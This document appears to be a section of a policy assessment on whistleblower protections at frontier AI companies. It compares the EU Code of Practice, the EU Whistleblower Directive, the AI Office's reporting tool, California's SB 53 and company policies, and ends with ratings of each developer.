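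If she writes to the board instead, the wording does not cover her, because directors are not an authority. This is odd, since most companies would much rather hear about the problem first. How the company treats her would still be relevant to check 14, on whether it acts appropriately on internal reports. OpenAI has already faced a dispute of this kind. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher it dismissed in April 2024, said a major reason was a memo on weak security that he had shared with directors. OpenAI denied that the concerns he had raised with the board led to his dismissal.

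The indicator protects a person "publishing or providing information" to competent authorities, which leaves unclear whether an employee can safely talk to a journalist. A newspaper interview is covered only if "to competent authorities" applies to "providing" alone. This wider reading seems slightly better, because people do not normally publish something to a regulator, and the drafters presumably had a reason for adding "publishing", which was not in the third draft. But it would protect public statements more generously than EU law does, and an employee would be unwise to rely on it.

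Finally, she may be mistaken, perhaps because another team had run a better test that she did not know about. The indicator still protects her report to the AI Office if she had reasonable grounds to believe the report was true. Without this rule, only people with complete information could report safely, and hardly anyone has complete information at a company that restricts access to test results.

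### How a commitment became an example

The protection became weaker as the drafting went on.

| Version | Form | Main content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second draft | Commitment 18 | Reporting channels, deadlines for replies, confidentiality and protection from all forms of retaliation |
| Third draft | Commitment II.13 | No retaliation against workers who inform the authorities, and a yearly reminder of any AI Office mailbox |
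| Final Code | Two examples in Measure 8.3 | No retaliation, and yearly information about the company's own policy |

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) summarised the main duties in the EU Whistleblower Directive and applied them to signatories with more than 50 employees. It also proposed performance indicators, under which companies would have documented how many AI-related reports they received, by type of concern, and how long they took to respond. These figures would have helped an assessor with check 14, but they are now missing.

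The third draft, which the European Commission released in March 2025, kept whistleblower protection as a separate commitment but reduced it to one sentence. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British institute that studies AI and society, said the draft had "seemingly stripped back" the protections. The final version moved them into the list of examples.

Even so, some of the final wording is better. It protects any person instead of any worker, specifies what retaliation includes, and explicitly covers honest mistakes.

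The drafters do not appear to have explained the change of status, but one plausible reason is legal. The second draft based its commitment on Article 87 of the AI Act, which applies the Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. The Code exists to help companies comply with Articles 53 and 55, so one could object that a commitment repeating a duty from elsewhere did not belong in it. Treating non-retaliation as a sign of good risk culture ties it to Article 55. That would explain the change, but the drafters could have made the same connection and still written "Signatories will not retaliate".

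### The EU Whistleblower Directive

*Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) sets the binding EU rules, which each member state has had to turn into national law. It protects employees, contractors, shareholders, directors, trainees, former staff and job applicants who report breaches of EU law that they learned about through work. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of the report.

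A person qualifies for protection if she had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and concerned a breach within the Directive's scope. She can report a reasonable suspicion, including that a breach is very likely to happen. She can go to the authorities without first telling her employer. Reports to EU bodies, including the AI Office, receive the same protection as reports to national authorities.

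The EU Whistleblower Directive also requires companies with 50 or more workers to have an internal reporting channel. The company must keep the reporter's identity confidential, confirm receipt within seven days, assign the case to an impartial person and give feedback within three months. The threshold applies to each legal entity, so a small European subsidiary of a large American developer might not need its own channel. Its workers would still be protected from retaliation.

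If a protected person suffers harm after reporting, the employer must prove that it acted for other reasons. This helps because companies seldom admit to retaliation, and employees rarely have access to the messages that would prove it. Under the Directive, people also cannot sign away these rights in a contract, including a confidentiality agreement.

Going to the press is riskier because the Directive generally protects a public statement only if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report, if there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or if reporting to the authorities would be unsafe or pointless. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, member states have implemented this part differently, often with restrictions that make going public a last resort.

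Two limits matter most for AI companies. The first is that the Directive protects reports about breaches of law, whereas the Code's indicator protects reports about systemic risks. An evaluator who thinks a lawful release was reckless may have no breach of law to report, although in practice she could often argue that a careless assessment violates Article 55.

The bigger problem is that the protection applies to people whose working relationship is governed by EU law, and most staff who build and test the largest models work in California. A researcher in Paris may be fully protected while a colleague in San Francisco who ran a test and knows far more about it is not. Mistral is the exception among the eight companies because it is based in France. It has published no whistleblower policy, but its staff probably have the strongest legal protection.

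### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office opened its own whistleblower channel in November 2025. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) describes it as a tool for people with a professional connection to a provider, including employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. They can write in any official EU language and attach documents. The AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days, says within fourteen whether it can handle the case, and gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

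According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, users can stay anonymous, even when they answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. This is especially useful for concerns about governance. If a user reported in a single message that the board never saw a worrying test result, a small office would know which minutes to request, and a follow-up question could establish who had decided to withhold the result.

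For its first eight months, the tool offered confidentiality but no guarantee against retaliation. As Pingen explains, the Directive covers reports about breaches of the AI Act only from 2 August 2026. Someone who reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office in July 2026 was therefore too early for this protection, but might have qualified anyway because the Directive already covered the security of networks and information systems.

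The tool also accepts reports that the law does not protect. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, quotes the AI Office as welcoming information on any activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust. If such an activity breaks no EU law, the person who reports it may have only anonymity to rely on, which offers little protection in a team of six evaluators.

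### California's SB 53

SB 53 fills part of the gap for staff in California. It bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against a covered employee who reports a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Under the law, a single incident is catastrophic if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe what she reports, so honest mistakes are protected here too.

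California law is more specific on this than anything in the Code. Someone reporting a risk can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give the reporter monthly updates. Officers and directors must receive the reports at least quarterly, except those accused in a report.

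The law's counterpart to check 15 requires companies either to keep a notice of these rights on display or to send one to covered employees every year and have them acknowledge it. A company that chooses the yearly notice should have records that the AI Office could request.

The weak point is the definition of a covered employee, which includes only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The evaluator in the example qualifies, but a product engineer who sees that someone has deleted a bad test result may not. However, California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a violation of state or federal law.

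| The evaluator's report | The Code's indicator | EU Directive | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To the AI Office | Covered | Covered, if it concerns a breach | Does not mention foreign authorities |
| To the board | Outside the wording | Covered as an internal report | Probably covered |
| To a journalist | Unclear | Covered in limited cases | Not covered |
| Mistaken, but on reasonable grounds | Covered, if made to an authority | Covered | Covered |

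The first row matters most for the Code. If the evaluator works in San Francisco under a Californian contract, the Directive probably does not protect her report to the AI Office, and SB 53 does not clearly protect it either. The Code's indicator covers her report, but it is only an example in a voluntary code, so she cannot sue under it. AIWI notes that US insiders may qualify for protection through the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. That would help if the company had misled investors about the model, but it is an indirect way to protect a warning about biological weapons.

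The AI Office could reduce this problem without new legislation by asking each signatory to promise in its framework that it will treat reports to the AI Office like reports to US authorities, wherever the employee works.

### What company policies promise

Company policies can cover people and concerns that the law leaves out. Of the eight developers that the Future of Life Institute compared, only OpenAI had published a whistleblower policy by late 2025. Anthropic published its policy in 2026, and Google DeepMind published its own that year through the institute's survey.

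| Company | Concerns covered | Channel | Reports outside the company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | Anonymous, with a route to a director if the officer is the subject | Non-disparagement terms may not block public safety concerns |
| OpenAI | A range of legal and policy violations | Integrity Line, a hotline; staff who handle reports can investigate senior management | Promises to respect legally protected disclosures |
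| Google | Breaches of the code of conduct, which also covers the extended workforce | Several internal contacts | Staff may take suspected illegality to a government agency |
| Microsoft | Its frontier framework and AI governance in general | Existing company channels, with an anonymous option | The framework does not mention them |
| xAI | Imminent threats to public safety | Described only in a survey reply | Government agencies |
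| Meta | Breaches of the code of conduct | Integrity hotline | The separate whistleblower policy is not public |

Most companies ignore the problem of what to do when a report is about the person responsible for handling reports, and Anthropic has the best answer to it. However, its reporting policy covers a narrower range of concerns. It deals with breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which has contained fewer fixed limits since version 3. If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make a reckless decision that the Responsible Scaling Policy allows, an employee has no breach to report. Anthropic has other channels for safety concerns, but it would be better if it clearly promised that the same protections apply to them.

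Microsoft's promise is short but sensibly broad. Employees can raise concerns about AI governance in general, so they do not have to prove that anyone broke a rule.

xAI's August 2025 promise has the opposite problem. It lets employees go to government agencies about "imminent threats to public safety", but a badly designed biology test creates no imminent threat. It creates a risk that the company will miss one next year. In its reply to the institute's survey, xAI also described protection from retaliation and a person in charge of whistleblowing, but its staff would be safer if these promises were in a public document.

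Google and Meta rely mostly on general codes of conduct. Both codes ban retaliation, and Google's applies to contractors and temporary staff as well as employees. But the codes were written mainly to address bribery, harassment and conflicts of interest, so someone worried about a model has to guess whether they cover her concern. Meta's code refers to a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy that the institute could not find.

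SaferAI's scores for speak-up culture rank the companies somewhat differently. Anthropic and G42 scored 90%, and Microsoft and xAI scored 75%. OpenAI scored 25%, but that score doesn't take its separate policy into account. xAI's high score is the hardest to accept as a guide to Measure 8.3, because xAI's framework protects reports about far fewer dangers than OpenAI's policy does. G42's framework, which SaferAI helped write, combines a reporting channel with protection from retaliation.

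### Whether staff know the policies

AIWI campaigned in 2025 for the largest developers to publish their whistleblower policies. Unless a policy is public, outsiders cannot check it for gaps, and prospective employees cannot consider it before signing a contract. The campaign also presented evidence that many people inside AI companies do not know their employer's policy.

Insiders who talk to a whistleblower organisation may not be typical, so this evidence cannot show how common the problem is. The claim is still plausible, because most people have no reason to read a whistleblowing policy until they need it. A company could easily test it by asking in a staff survey where to report a concern about a model and whether the policy protects a report to the AI Office.

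Publishing the whistleblower policy also lets an employee with a concern read it at home. Opening it on the company's internal network may leave a record that she did so.

### OpenAI's non-disparagement terms

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements that banned them for life from criticising the company and forbade them to mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, declined to sign and expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth.

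After the news site Vox published the terms, Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to equity. He also said the company had never taken back anyone's shares. OpenAI removed the terms and released most former employees from them. In June, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" the public about risks from AI. In July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had also discouraged staff from contacting regulators. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected such disclosures, and in October it published the Raising Concerns Policy.

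An agreement like this can silence critics more effectively than dismissal. Firing a critic attracts attention, whereas the agreement keeps people quiet without anyone having to punish them, and outsiders see only an ordinary departure. A lack of retaliation cases at OpenAI before May 2024 would therefore have been poor evidence of a healthy culture.

In early 2024, OpenAI's admission would have supported a rating of "contradicted" on check 16. By July 2025, the company had withdrawn the terms and published a policy against retaliation, so "partly met" is fairer. In July 2024, Anthropic also renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements, and it then added a commitment on the subject to its Responsible Scaling Policy.

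### Retaliation claims in 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent public claims show how a company treats critics in general. They do not concern systemic risk from AI models, so they are only indirect evidence on check 16.

Meta has the most troubling record. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US labour board ruled that some of its confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses were illegal. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who published a critical memoir in 2025, faced a $50,000 fine each time she broke an order not to disparage the company, according to Louise Haigh, a British member of parliament. Meta said she had signed the agreement voluntarily. Attaullah Baig, who worked on security at WhatsApp, sued Meta in September 2025, alleging that managers retaliated after he warned that users' data was poorly protected. Meta said it had dismissed him for poor performance.

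In several older disputes at Google, researchers raised ethical or scientific objections and then lost their jobs. The company usually described these as security or academic disputes. A more recent lawsuit is less relevant because it does not concern AI risk. In November 2025, William Huesman, a former Google cloud director, claimed in the suit that his supervisor had blacklisted him for reporting the supervisor's misconduct. Google had not responded to a request for comment.

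OpenAI faced another such claim in early 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported that it had dismissed a policy executive who opposed its plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. OpenAI said that she had committed misconduct, which she denied, and that her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because the company holds the personnel file and privacy law gives it a legitimate reason not to publish it.

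xAI insiders leaked documents to Business Insider in July 2025 about a project that asked more than 200 employees to record their faces to train Grok. The leakers stayed anonymous, so xAI had no identified person to retaliate against. They may have lacked confidence in the internal channel or thought publicity would work faster. The institute found no public reports of retaliation at Anthropic between its July and December 2025 editions.

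### Verdicts on checks 15 and 16

A company gets partial credit on check 15 if the policy itself has become public. A mention of the policy elsewhere is not enough, because it does not help a worker find the policy. No company has shown that it tells staff about the policy every year. For check 16, a written ban on retaliation is enough for "partly met".

| Company | Check 15, July 2025 | Check 15, December 2026 | Check 16, July 2025 | Check 16, December 2026 |
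| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Not shown | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
| OpenAI | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Google DeepMind | Not shown | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Microsoft | Not shown | Not shown | Partly met | Partly met |
| Amazon | Not shown | Not shown | Partly met | Partly met |
| Meta | Not shown | Not shown | Partly met | Partly met |
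| xAI | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Partly met |
| Mistral | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

Amazon, Meta and Anthropic received the same verdict on check 16, but their protections differ greatly. Amazon has only a general ban on retaliation in its code of conduct. Meta also bans retaliation but has a history of enforcing silence. Anthropic has a policy written for safety concerns and no known case against it. None of them can easily reach "met", because a company cannot prove from public documents that it has never punished anyone for reporting a risk.

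An internal auditor could check for retaliation much more directly by comparing the pay, promotions and departures of everyone who reported a concern about a model in the past three years with those of colleagues in similar jobs. At a small developer, too few people would have reported concerns for a statistical comparison, but the auditor could still read each file and interview the people who left. The AI Office could ask for the results without learning any names.
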